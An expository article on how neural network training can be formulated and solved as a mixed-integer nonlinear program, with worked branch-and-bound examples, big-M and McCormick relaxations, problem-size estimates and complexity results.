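# Training neural networks seen through operations research and mixed-integer nonlinear optimisation

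## What do mathematical programming and neural network training each do?

Operations research is the branch of applied mathematics that deals with decisions such as where to put a depot, which crew flies which route, and how much of each product to make. Its practitioners write these decisions in a standard form, called a mathematical program, and build algorithms that look for the best decision and, where possible, prove that no better one exists. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, and training it means choosing those numbers so that the function makes small errors on a set of examples. Training can also be written as a mathematical program, but in practice practitioners in the two fields use different algorithms and accept different evidence that a problem has been solved.

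### Mathematical programs and their classes

A mathematical program consists of decision variables (the numbers to choose), an objective to minimise or maximise, and constraints that the variables must satisfy. A choice that satisfies every constraint is feasible. Belotti, Kirches and colleagues (2012), in *Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Optimization*, write the general form as

minimise f(x) subject to c(x) ≤ 0, x ∈ X, and xᵢ a whole number for every i in I.

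Here f is the objective, c collects the constraints, X is a bounded region with flat sides, and I lists the variables that must take integer values. The problem is a mixed-integer nonlinear program (MINLP). If f and c are linear, it becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). If no variable has to be an integer, it is a nonlinear program, or a linear program when f and c are also linear.

Choosing warehouses is a standard example. In the version that Graves (2003), in *Introduction to Integer Linear Programming*, sets for students, a firm has a list of candidate sites, a fixed yearly cost for opening each one, and a cost per unit for supplying each customer from each site. Wu (2026), in *Integer Programming*, puts a basic form of the problem into symbols. Let yᵢ be 1 if the firm opens warehouse i and 0 if it doesn't, and let xᵢⱼ be the amount that warehouse i ships to customer j. The firm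 minimises

Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ + Σᵢ fᵢyᵢ,

the shipping bill plus the opening bill, subject to

- Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = dⱼ for each customer j, so that everyone's demand dⱼ is met;
- Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ yᵢ Σⱼ dⱼ for each warehouse i, so that a closed warehouse ships nothing;
- xᵢⱼ ≥ 0, and yᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

The middle constraint expresses a yes-or-no decision arithmetically. When yᵢ is 0, the right-hand side is 0. When yᵢ is 1, the right-hand side equals total demand, which no warehouse needs to exceed, so the constraint has no effect.

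As written, this is a MILP. If the firm has already signed its leases and only has to choose the shipments, the problem is a linear program. If congestion makes the cost per unit rise with volume, the objective is nonlinear, and the problem is a nonlinear program if the leases are settled or a MINLP if they are not. Checking every possible set of leases is impractical, since fifty candidate sites allow about 10¹⁵ combinations. Even so, *A Branch-Bound Algorithm for Plant Location* (*Operations Research*, 1966) reports solving practical location problems with more than fifty plants.

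### Convexity, and why it matters more than linearity

A global minimum is the best feasible point overall. A local minimum is a feasible point that no feasible point near it can beat. Whether these can differ depends on convexity. A function f is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph:

f(θx + (1 − θ)y) ≤ θf(x) + (1 − θ)f(y) for every θ between 0 and 1.

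A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. When both the objective and the feasible set are convex, every local minimum is global, so an algorithm that only moves downhill can't get stuck at a suboptimal local minimum. Boyd and Vandenberghe write in *Convex Optimization* that the division between easy and hard problems is between convex and nonconvex ones, rather than between linear and nonlinear ones as people used to think.

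Requiring variables to be whole numbers makes the feasible set nonconvex, because it excludes values between 0 and 1, for example. By convention, specialists still call a MINLP convex if the functions f and c are convex, regardless of the integer requirement.

### Relaxations, bounds and branch and bound

A solver deals with the missing points by first solving a relaxation, an easier problem that loosens some of the constraints, for example by letting a warehouse be 40% open. Every feasible solution of the original problem is also feasible in the relaxation, so the relaxed optimum is at least as good as the true one. It is therefore a bound on the true optimum, and if the objective is to minimise cost, no feasible plan can cost less. Any feasible solution gives a bound from the other side. The optimality gap is the difference between the value of the best solution found and the best proven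 bound, and a gap of zero proves that the solution is optimal.

Branch and bound is the procedure for closing that gap. Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published an early version in 1960. Wu demonstrates it on a small problem:

maximise 5x₁ + 8x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6, 5x₁ + 9x₂ ≤ 45, with x₁ and x₂ whole and not negative.

The variables x₁ and x₂ can represent the quantities of two products, with 6 days of labour and 45 sheets of material available. If fractions are allowed, the best plan is (2.25, 3.75), worth 41.25. Rounding it to (2, 4) uses 46 sheets, one too many. The nearest feasible whole-number plan, (2, 3), is worth only 34. So the solver splits the problem on a fractional variable, here into x₂ ≤ 3 and x₂ ≥ 4, and solves the relaxation of each part.

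| Part examined | Best plan with fractions allowed | Value | Best whole plan so far | Bound on all whole plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | (2.25, 3.75) | 41.25 | none | 41 |
| x₂ ≤ 3 | (3, 3) | 39 | 39 | 41 |
| x₂ ≥ 4 | (1.8, 4) | 41 | 39 | 41 |
| x₂ ≥ 4, x₁ ≥ 2 | none feasible | – | 39 | 41 |
| x₂ ≥ 4, x₁ ≤ 1 | (1, 4.44) | 40.56 | 39 | 40 |
| x₂ = 4, x₁ ≤ 1 | (1, 4) | 37 | 39 | 40 |
| x₂ ≥ 5, x₁ ≤ 1 | (0, 5) | 40 | 40 | 40 |

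The bounds are whole numbers because whole quantities at whole prices give a whole total. The solver drops a part if it has no feasible point, if its relaxed optimum is already in whole numbers, or if its bound shows that it can't contain a better plan than the best found so far. Otherwise it splits the part again. The search ends when no parts are left to split, which proves that the plan (0, 5) is optimal.

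Belotti and colleagues show that, for a convex MINLP on a bounded region, this loop finishes after finitely many steps, though the number of steps can be very large. One search tree they show had more than 10,000 nodes after six minutes of computing. The problem class is NP-hard, and no known method is fast in every case.

When functions are nonconvex, the relaxation at each node may have several local minima, and a downhill method that stops in one of them gives no valid bound. *A Comparative Study of MINLP and MPVC Formulations* (2025) states that ordinary nonlinear branch and bound finds the global optimum of a convex MINLP but only feasible solutions of a nonconvex one. Spatial branch and bound addresses this, and *Volume Formulae for the Convex Hull of the Graph* (2025) describes it as the main framework behind global MINLP solvers. The solver replaces each nonconvex function with a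 convex one that lies below it, then splits the ranges of continuous variables as well as integer ones. On a shorter range the convex function fits more tightly, which improves the bound.

### Lagrange multipliers and the KKT conditions

Bounds can also come from putting a price on the constraints. Take the problem of minimising f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and hⱼ(x) = 0. The Lagrangian adds the constraints to the objective, each with a weight called a Lagrange multiplier:

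L(x, λ, ν) = f(x) + Σᵢ λᵢgᵢ(x) + Σⱼ νⱼhⱼ(x), with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

For any such weights, the lowest value of L over all x, feasible or not, is a lower bound on the true optimum. The duality gap is the difference between the true optimum and the best such bound. The gap is zero for a convex problem with linear equalities if some feasible point satisfies all the inequalities strictly. For nonconvex problems the bound is still valid, but it may be far below the optimum.

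At the optimum of a well-behaved problem, a multiplier is also a shadow price, the rate at which the optimal objective changes as the constraint loosens. In the two-product example with fractions allowed, the multipliers are 1.25 for labour and 0.75 for material. A seventh day of labour therefore raises the best value by 1.25, from 41.25 to 42.5. Shadow prices are less reliable when the variables must be whole numbers. Half a day of extra labour raises the best value by 0.625 in the relaxation but doesn't change it in the whole-number problem.

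The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions describe what an optimum looks like in these terms:

- gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and hⱼ(x) = 0: the point is feasible.
- λᵢ ≥ 0: loosening a constraint never makes the optimum worse, so no price is negative.
- λᵢgᵢ(x) = 0: a constraint with slack has a price of zero.
- ∇f(x) + Σᵢ λᵢ∇gᵢ(x) + Σⱼ νⱼ∇hⱼ(x) = 0: the pull of the objective and the push of the constraints cancel out.

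The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes of a function in each of its variables. A point that meets the four KKT conditions is a global optimum if the problem is convex, but in a nonconvex problem it may be only a local minimum, or not a minimum at all. Without constraints, only ∇f(x) = 0 remains, and this is the condition that matters most for neural networks.

### What training a network involves

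A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, write a typical layer as

x⁽ʲ⁾ = s(Wⱼx⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ + bⱼ).

Layer j multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix Wⱼ, adds a vector bⱼ, and applies a nonlinear function s, the activation function, to each entry. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, a), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The entries of all the matrices and vectors are the network's parameters, loosely called its weights w, and they are the decision variables of training.

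A loss function ℓ measures how far the output h(x; w) is from the correct answer y. The average loss over the n training examples is the empirical risk:

Rₙ(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ; w), yᵢ).

Developers train a classifier by minimising a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes it makes. The number of mistakes is the natural measure, but it changes in whole-number jumps, and Bottou and colleagues note that minimising it directly is a combinatorial problem, impractical at large scale.

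Gradient descent then lowers the risk step by step, moving the weights a little way against the gradient each time. Computing the full gradient means going through every example, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a random sample. In its simplest form SGD draws one example i and updates

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − αₖ∇ℓᵢ(wₖ),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on that example and αₖ is the step size. An algorithm called backpropagation, which has its own reading in terms of multipliers, supplies the gradient cheaply.

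A network with a single weight shows how gradient descent can succeed or fail. Let h(x; w) = max(0, wx), with one training example, x = 2 and y = 3, and squared error as the loss. At w = 1, the output is 2, the loss is 1 and the gradient is −4. A step of size 0.1 moves the weight to 1.4 and cuts the loss to 0.04. At w = −1, the ReLU outputs zero and the loss is 9 for that weight and every nearby one. The gradient is therefore zero and descent stays at w = −1, although w = 1.5 would fit the example exactly. This point is a local minimum in the weak sense that no nearby weight gives a lower loss. Real networks have many more directions in which to escape, but their losses are also nonconvex, and Bottou and colleagues call the training problem intractable to solve to global optimality.

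### A bound or a test score

The final goal of training is low expected risk, the average loss over all the inputs the network might receive. Low empirical risk doesn't guarantee this. Bottou and colleagues give the example of a function that memorises every training example and guesses on everything else, which has zero empirical risk but is useless. Nobody can compute the expected risk without knowing the distribution the inputs come from, so developers divide their data. They fit the weights on a training set, compare candidate networks on a validation set, and keep a test set aside to estimate the performance of the one they choose.

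A global solver for mathematical programs returns a solution and a bound on the optimal value. If the search in the table had stopped one row early, the user would have had a plan worth 39 and a proof that no plan is worth more than 40. Training returns weights with a measured test score. Boyd and Vandenberghe give neural network training as an example of a problem local methods can handle, but warn that these methods give no information about how far the result is from optimal.

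The test score carries a statistical guarantee. If a classifier is fixed before anyone looks at the test data, Hoeffding's inequality, which Bottou and colleagues quote, bounds the difference between its measured and true error rates by √(ln(2/η)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − η, where n is the number of independent test examples. With 10,000 examples, the bound is about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. It applies to new inputs from the same source, about which an optimality gap gives no information, but it doesn't show whether other weights would have done better.

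### Earlier contact between the fields

SGD comes from a statistics paper, *A Stochastic Approximation Method* by Robbins and Monro (1951). It shows how to find the setting x at which an average response M(x) equals a target when an experimenter sees only noisy individual responses. Its rule chooses successive settings that converge in probability to this x. If M(x) is the gradient of a function and the target is zero, the same idea gives a method for minimising that function from random samples.

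Linear programming reached classification in the following decade. In *Linear and Nonlinear Separation of Patterns by Linear Programming*, Mangasarian (1965) showed how to find a plane or curved surface that separates two sets of points. The method works because, once the points are known, requiring a point to lie on a given side is a linear inequality in the coefficients of the surface. Some patterns need more than one plane, and the multisurface method builds up several by solving linear programs greedily. Bennett and Mangasarian later pointed out that this method is equivalent to a feedforward network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), so people using it were in effect training small neural networks by linear programming.

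*The Interplay of Optimization and Machine Learning Research* (Bennett and Parrado-Hernández, 2006) describes two fields that were by then routinely borrowing from each other. According to the paper, researchers in mathematical programming value accuracy, speed and robustness. Machine learning researchers want good performance on new data, so they have little use for extra digits of accuracy and prefer simpler algorithms that run in reasonable time.

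The two fields have recently come closest in work on the ReLU. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear: it divides its input space into regions with flat sides and acts as a linear function on each. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025; published in the *INFORMS Journal on Computing* in 2026) surveys what follows from this, including the use of linear and mixed-integer linear programming to train networks, verify them, shrink them and embed them in larger decision problems. Most of these uses rely on the fact that each ReLU is either on or off, so a variable restricted to 0 or 1 can represent its state, much as it can represent whether a warehouse is open.

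## How is training written as a mixed-integer nonlinear program?

In gradient descent, the weights are the only unknowns, and everything else is computed from them. A mathematical program must also treat the intermediate results as variables, because its constraints can refer only to variables and known numbers. The program for a ReLU network therefore contains the weights and biases and, for every ReLU and every training example, an activation value h and a binary variable z that indicates whether the ReLU is on. Each training example has its own activations, but all examples share one set of weights, a structure that Patil and Mintz (2022) call the backbone of their formulation in *A Mixed-Integer Programming Approach to Training Dense Neural Networks*.

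For a network with one hidden layer and one output, the program is

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(oᵢ, yᵢ)

subject to, for every example i and hidden neuron k,

- aᵢₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼxᵢⱼ + bₖ, the neuron's weighted sum, called its pre-activation;
- hᵢₖ = max(0, aᵢₖ), its activation;
- oᵢ = Σₖ vₖhᵢₖ + c, the network's output.

The weights and biases w, b, v and c are to be chosen, and x and y are data. The constraints make the variables agree with what the network would compute. Unlike the constraints in the warehouse problem, which rule out bad plans, they allow any weights, since any weights give a feasible point once the activations are filled in. The optimum is therefore the lowest training loss that the architecture can reach. A linear solver can't use the second line as it stands, and the third line multiplies two unknowns.

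### Replacing the ReLU with an on/off variable

Four inequalities and a binary variable reproduce h = max(0, a) exactly:

- h ≥ a
- h ≥ 0
- h ≤ a + M(1 − z)
- h ≤ Mz

M is a constant at least as large as the largest possible value of |a|. If z = 1, the third inequality becomes h ≤ a, so h = a, and the second then requires a ≥ 0. If z = 0, the fourth forces h to zero, and the first then requires a ≤ 0. This is the big-M formulation, and the warehouse constraint had the same form, with total demand as its M.

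Choosing M requires limits on the weights, which ordinary training doesn't impose. Suppose every weight lies between −1 and 1, there are no biases, and 784 inputs between 0 and 1 feed layers of 100 neurons each. A pre-activation can then reach 784 in the first layer, 78,400 in the second and 7.84 million in the third. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) warns that too large an M causes numerical trouble and too small an M makes the formulation invalid. A large M also weakens the relaxation. If z is one half, a ReLU with zero input can output anything up to M/2. Huchette and colleagues note that the resulting bound can be arbitrarily bad.

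### An example with one weight

Suppose we train the network max(0, wx) on three pairs of input and correct output: (1, 1), (2, 0) and (−1, 1). The loss is the sum of the squared errors.

If w is zero or positive, the outputs are w, 2w and 0. The loss is (w − 1)² + (2w)² + 1 = 5w² − 2w + 2, which has a minimum of 1.8 at w = 0.2. If w is negative, the outputs are 0, 0 and −w. The loss is then 1 + (w + 1)², which has a minimum of 1 at w = −1. Between these two minima the loss rises to 2 at w = 0.

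Gradient descent from w = 0.5 finds the wrong minimum. The gradient there is 10w − 2 = 3, so a step of size 0.05 moves the weight to 0.35. The next steps lead to 0.275 and 0.2375, each halving the distance to 0.2. The gradient is zero at 0.2, so the descent stops there, where the loss is 80% above the best possible.

To write the same problem as a mixed-integer program, let w range from −2 to 2. The pre-activations are w, 2w and −w, with absolute values of at most 4, so M = 4 is enough. The inputs are known numbers, so every constraint is linear, and the objective is a convex quadratic. Branch and bound could proceed as follows.

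| Binaries fixed | Solution of the relaxation | Lower bound on the loss | Best network so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | w = 0, h = (1, 0, 1) | 0 | w = 0, loss 2 |
| z₁ = 0 | w = −1, h = (0, 0, 1) | 1 | w = −1, loss 1 |
| z₁ = 1 | w = 0.2, h = (0.2, 0.4, 1) | 0.8 | w = −1, loss 1 |
| z₁ = 1, z₃ = 0 | w = 0.2, h = (0.2, 0.4, 0) | 1.8 | w = −1, loss 1 |
| z₁ = 1, z₃ = 1 | w = 0, h = (0, 0, 0) | 2 | w = −1, loss 1 |

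In the first row, half-on ReLUs fit all three examples perfectly with a weight of zero, so the lower bound is 0 and rules nothing out. Fixing z₁ splits the problem by the sign of w. The negative side has a bound of 1, which w = −1 attains. The positive side has a bound of 0.8 because the third ReLU can still be partly on, so it could contain a better solution. Once the solver also fixes z₃, both remaining parts have bounds above 1, and it discards them, including the point w = 0.2 where gradient descent stopped. This proves that w = −1 is optimal.

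Three binaries allow eight combinations, but because the single weight w controls all three, only two occur when w isn't zero. Either the first two ReLUs are on and the third is off, or the reverse. In larger networks, shared weights also make the binaries depend on each other, although the solver has to derive this from the constraints.

The example also shows what happens when M is too small. With M = 1.5, the weight −1 becomes infeasible because it gives the second example a pre-activation of −2, which neither value of z allows. The solver would return w = −0.75, with a loss of 1.0625, and report it as optimal.

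### Products of two unknowns

A neuron in the first layer multiplies unknown weights by known data. In later layers, each product vh multiplies a weight v by an activation h, and both are unknown. The graph of such a product is a saddle, which is neither convex nor concave, so the program becomes a nonconvex MINLP.

The literature isn't always clear about whether the training problem is linear. Ataei, Hasaj and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Programming Models for Exact and Interpretable Formulation of Neural Networks*, call their training model a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), although one of its constraints multiplies the unknown weight matrix by the unknown activations of the previous layer. Aftabi, Moradi and Mahroo (2024), in *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program*, say explicitly that this product prevents the usual ReLU formulations for trained networks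 from carrying over to training. The same product appears in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), which encodes the training steps themselves, with a separate set of weight variables for each iteration.

A network with one hidden layer and a single output can avoid this problem. Doubling a ReLU's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight leaves the network's output unchanged, so every outgoing weight can be rescaled to 1 or −1. Huchette and colleagues explain that once these signs and the on/off pattern are fixed, the remaining problem is convex for any convex loss. In a deeper network, however, a neuron usually has many outgoing weights, and rescaling can normalise only one of them.

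Another way is to train one layer at a time. *ReLU activated Multilayer Neural Networks trained with Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (Goebbels, 2020) starts at the output layer and works backwards. Each layer's inputs are known numbers from the rest of the network, so choosing its weights is a MILP. A second program keeps those weights fixed and finds the inputs that would have suited the layer best, which become the targets for the layer before it. Each step is linear, but solving every step to optimality doesn't make the whole network optimal.

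A global solver keeps the product and relaxes it. Let u stand for vh, with v between v₋ and v₊ and h between h₋ and h₊. The McCormick envelope replaces u = vh with four linear inequalities:

- u ≥ v₋h + h₋v − v₋h₋
- u ≥ v₊h + h₊v − v₊h₊
- u ≤ v₊h + h₋v − v₊h₋
- u ≤ v₋h + h₊v − v₋h₊

The first inequality comes from multiplying out (v − v₋)(h − h₋) ≥ 0, which holds because neither factor is negative. The other three come from the other pairs of limits. According to *Enhancements of Discretization Approaches for Non-Convex Mixed-Integer Quadratically Constraint Quadratic Programming* (2023), the four inequalities describe the convex hull of a single product over those ranges, so no convex relaxation of it can be tighter.

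The largest error is one quarter of the product of the two ranges:

(v₊ − v₋)(h₊ − h₋)/4.

To see why, let s and t be the positions of v and h within their ranges, each running from 0 to 1. In units of the product of the ranges' widths, the first inequality's bound is below the true value by st and the second's by (1 − s)(1 − t). The tighter bound applies, so the error is the smaller of these two numbers. *Two-Stage Dual Dynamic Programming with Application to Nonlinear Hydro Scheduling* (2019) shows that the largest error must lie where the two planes meet. Here they meet where s + t = 1, and the error there is s(1 − s), which reaches its maximum of one quarter at the midpoint. The upper inequalities give the same maximum error.

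For a weight v between −1 and 1 and an activation h between 0 and 4, the largest error in the relaxed product is 2. At v = 0 and h = 2, the true product is 0, but the relaxation accepts anything from −2 to 2. The relaxed pre-activation of a neuron with 100 such connections can therefore be wrong by 200. Each weight also appears in one product per training example. *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* (Boland, 2015) studies how much looser the relaxation of a sum of products can be when each product is relaxed separately rather than the sum as a whole.

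When spatial branch and bound splits a weight's range in half, the envelope's largest error also halves. *Constrained Pricing under Finite Mixtures of Logit* (2026) notes that the envelope becomes exact when either variable's range shrinks to a single value. Patil and Mintz split the ranges in advance, dividing each weight's range into P pieces and adding binaries that select one piece. This reduces the largest error by a factor of P and leaves a MILP, whose solution only approximates that of the original problem. They left testing of the ReLU version to later work.

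### The loss function

Squared error gives a convex quadratic objective, and absolute error becomes linear with a few extra variables. Classifiers usually have one output oⱼ per class and use the cross-entropy loss

log Σⱼ exp(oⱼ) − o_y,

where o_y is the output for the correct class. This is convex in the outputs, so a nonlinear solver can use it unchanged. To keep the program linear, Patil and Mintz replace the logarithm of the sum with the largest output, which is never too high and is too low by at most the logarithm of the number of classes.

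That guarantee is weak. With ten classes, the substitute loss can differ from the cross-entropy by 2.3 per example, which is the cross-entropy of a network that gives every class the same probability. Such a network has a substitute loss of zero, the best possible value. Patil and Mintz recognise this problem and add constraints, with more binary variables, that force the outputs to differ.

### How large the program becomes

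The program has one on/off binary for each hidden ReLU on each training example. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. A network with 100 hidden ReLUs and ten outputs has 79,510 weights and biases, but the program for training it on all 60,000 images has 6 million binaries.

Much of the work that combines neural networks with integer programming deals with networks whose weights are already known. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) distinguishes training, where the parameters are decision variables, from optimising over a trained network, which means searching for extreme cases of a fixed function. For example, verification can check whether any small change to an image would change its label.

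| | Training on 60,000 images | Analysing the trained network around one image |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | known | 784 unknowns |
| Weights and biases | 79,510 unknowns | known |
| On/off binaries | 6,000,000 | at most 100 |
| Products of two unknowns | 60,000,000 | none |

The 60 million products come from the 1,000 weights between the hidden layer and the outputs, each multiplied by a different activation for every image. If the weights are fixed, each product is a constant times a variable, so the model with the four big-M inequalities is a MILP. The binaries matter only because the image can vary. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) points out that fixing the input also fixes every other variable. A ReLU that stays on, or stays off, for every allowed input needs no binary, so the number of binaries needed may be well below 100.

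Aftabi and colleagues formulated two trained digit classifiers, one with 70 hidden ReLUs and one with 496, to search for a misclassified variant of one image. The searches needed 70 and 496 binaries. Training the same networks exactly on 60,000 images would take 4.2 million and 29.8 million binaries. This difference matters because solving time is typically exponential in the number of binaries, according to *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026).

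Training also has a symmetry that makes the search longer. Swapping two hidden neurons together with their weights gives the same function, and 100 neurons can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways. A solver may examine many copies of the same network unless constraints rule them out. Ataei and colleagues remove most of the copies by requiring the neurons to be in descending order of the sum of their incoming weights.

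### Discrete choices about the network

So far, the binary variables have come from the ReLU, and the weights have been real numbers. Developers can also add discrete requirements, most commonly low precision, where each weight must come from a short list of values so that the network takes less memory. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents each such weight by binary variables. For example, a weight limited to −1, 0 and 1 can be written as v = δ₁ + δ₂ − 1, with δ₁ and δ₂ equal to 0 or 1.

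This requirement removes the nonlinearity of the constraints. The product vh becomes δ₁h + δ₂h − h, and if h lies between 0 and M, the product u = δh is exactly equivalent to

u ≥ 0, u ≤ h, u ≤ Mδ, u ≥ h − M(1 − δ).

These are the McCormick inequalities again, but here they have no error, because a binary variable is always at one end of its range. Low precision therefore helps the exact program, although the program still needs a binary variable for every ReLU on every training example. It makes gradient descent harder, because the rounding function has zero slope almost everywhere.

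Sparsity is the requirement that many weights be zero. Setting an exact limit on the number of nonzero weights takes one binary variable s per weight. The constraint −Bs ≤ w ≤ Bs, where B is the largest absolute value allowed for a weight, forces w to zero when s is zero, so limiting the sum of the s variables limits the number of connections in use. Ataei and colleagues use a method that takes less computation and needs no binaries. For each weight, they introduce a variable that is at least w and at least −w, and penalise it in the objective so that it equals |w| at the optimum. The penalty encourages zeros but doesn't fix how many there will be.

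The architecture can also be a decision. Ataei and colleagues give each hidden layer a binary γ that sets all its weights and activations to zero when γ = 0. Their constraints also turn off every hidden layer after one that is off. But the output layer takes its input only from the last hidden layer, so switching off any hidden layer makes the network's output constant. To choose the depth correctly, the program would need constraints that pass activations past the missing layers. The number of binaries for sparsity and architecture doesn't grow with the number of training examples. For the MNIST network, one binary per connection makes 79,400, against 6 million for the ReLUs.

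### Smooth activations and attention

Smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent have no on and off states, so a training program with real weights contains no integer variables and is a nonconvex nonlinear program. Huchette and colleagues describe two ways to handle such functions in trained networks. One is to enclose the curve between convex and concave bounds for spatial branch and bound, and the other is to approximate it with straight segments and solve a MILP.

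Li and colleagues use straight segments in training, with one binary variable per segment. Covering the hyperbolic tangent from −4 to 4 with 16 segments keeps the error below 0.025, but it takes 16 binary variables for each neuron and training example, compared with one for a ReLU. The MNIST network would need 96 million binary variables.

Binaries are optional even for ReLUs. The conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h(h − a) = 0 also define h = max(0, a), without integer variables. Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021), in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, used conditions of this kind, called complementarity constraints, for networks with fixed weights. They could handle much larger networks than with binaries, but could guarantee only local optimality.

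Attention, the mechanism that lets a language model combine information from different positions in a text, changes the program more. Each position i has a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector rᵢ, all of length d. The share of attention that position i gives to position j is

pᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d),

and the output at position i is Σⱼ pᵢⱼrⱼ. Queries and keys are themselves weight matrices times activations. Beyond the first layer, then, each term in the product qᵢ·kⱼ multiplies four unknowns during training, and an exponential, a ratio and a further product with the values follow.

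Fixing the weights makes the formulation linear for a ReLU network, but not for attention. The query, the key and the value all depend on the input, so the formulation still contains products of unknowns, as well as exponentials. The exponentials can often be avoided at the output of a classifier. Yang and colleagues show that requiring one class to be α times as probable as another is the same as requiring its output before the exponentials to be larger by log α, which is a linear constraint. This doesn't work inside an attention layer, because later layers need the actual values of pᵢⱼ.

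## How hard is it in theory to find the best weights?

Complexity theory studies how the worst-case time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. It deals mainly with yes-or-no questions, so theorists restate training as one: given an architecture, training examples and a threshold γ, do weights exist whose training loss is at most γ? Finding the best weights is at least as hard as answering this question, because comparing their loss with γ gives the answer.

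A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, or equivalently that P ≠ NP.

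For training, the obvious proof of a "yes" is a list of weights that reach the target loss. A "no" is harder to prove because it means that no weights reach it, and nobody knows a short form of proof that works for every such case. To close the optimality gap, the solver must prove a "no" by showing that no weights have a lower loss than the ones it found.

### Three threshold neurons

*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) studies a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron outputs +1 or −1, depending on whether its weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights classify every training example correctly is NP-complete. Stephen Judd had already shown this for networks with irregular connections and a growing number of hidden neurons, and their proof showed that the problem is hard even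 when the network is small and regular.

Their proof is a reduction: it translates a problem already known to be hard into a training problem. They start from set splitting, which asks whether a set can be divided into two parts so that none of certain listed subsets falls entirely within one part. Take the elements 1, 2 and 3, with the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The reduction creates these training examples:

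- a negative example for each element, at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1);
- a positive example for each subset, at (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1);
- a positive example at the origin.

Each hidden neuron corresponds to a plane, and the two planes together must cut off every negative example from the positive ones. The division into {1, 3} and {2} gives such planes. The plane −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ = −½ cuts off the negative examples for elements 1 and 3, and the plane 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ = −½ cuts off the one for element 2. Neither plane cuts off a positive example.

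The translation also works in reverse, because planes that fit the data never put a whole subset in one part. A plane that separated both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) from the origin would also separate their sum, (1, 1, 0), which is a positive example. Six more examples, in three extra dimensions, prevent the output neuron from combining the planes in any other way.

### A single ReLU

Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) proved in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* that minimising squared error is NP-hard even for a single ReLU with no hidden neurons, although ReLUs, unlike threshold neurons, have useful gradients.

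Fitting the data exactly with one ReLU is easy. An example with a positive label y requires w·x = y, and an example with label 0 requires w·x ≤ 0, so the weights can be found by linear programming. The problem becomes hard when no exact fit exists, because the optimiser must then choose the examples for which the ReLU outputs zero. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018), an earlier manuscript later merged into the work of Goel and colleagues, proves this hardness using set cover. Set cover is the standard operations research problem of deciding whether a given number of sets can together include every element, for example whether a given number of depots, chosen from the possible sites, can serve every customer.

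With two ReLUs, even finding an exact fit is NP-hard. A positive label can now come from either neuron or from both, so we again have to choose between cases. Approximating the minimum loss to within a constant factor is also NP-hard. An algorithm that guaranteed a loss within, say, 1,000 times the minimum would have to reach zero whenever zero is possible, so it would solve the exact problem.

It is more realistic to aim for an error within a fixed amount ε of the optimum. When the weights and data are bounded, Goel and colleagues give an algorithm for k ReLUs whose running time is a polynomial in the size of the data times 2 to a power proportional to k⁵/ε². For ten ReLUs and ε = 0.1, k⁵/ε² is 10 million. They also show that the 1/ε² in the exponent is unavoidable even for one ReLU, assuming that a certain problem of finding dense parts of graphs takes exponential time.

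### Listing every split of the data

These ReLU reductions need more and more inputs as the problem grows. With few inputs, a network with one hidden layer and one output has an exact algorithm that is much better than trying every on/off combination. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, use the fact that each hidden neuron divides the examples with a flat boundary, on one side of which it is on. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

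1. Rescale every outgoing weight to 1 or −1, and list all the sign combinations.
2. List every way in which a flat boundary can split the examples into "on" and "off", and choose one split for each neuron.
3. For each choice, minimise the loss over the remaining weights, subject to linear constraints that keep each example on its chosen side.
4. Keep the best result.

Step 3 solves the convex problem that remains once the signs and the on/off pattern are fixed. For the one-weight network in the previous section, the algorithm would solve just two such problems, one for each sign of the weight.

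A line can split N points in the plane, no three of them collinear, in N² − N + 2 ways, if we count the two choices of active side separately. For 1,000 points that makes 999,002. Three neurons can each use any of these splits, which gives about 10¹⁸ combinations, each with eight sign patterns for the output weights. The mixed-integer program for the same network has 3,000 binary variables and therefore about 10⁹⁰³ combinations, nearly all of which are geometrically impossible. Solving one convex problem for each remaining combination and sign pattern would still take about 250,000 years at a million problems per second.

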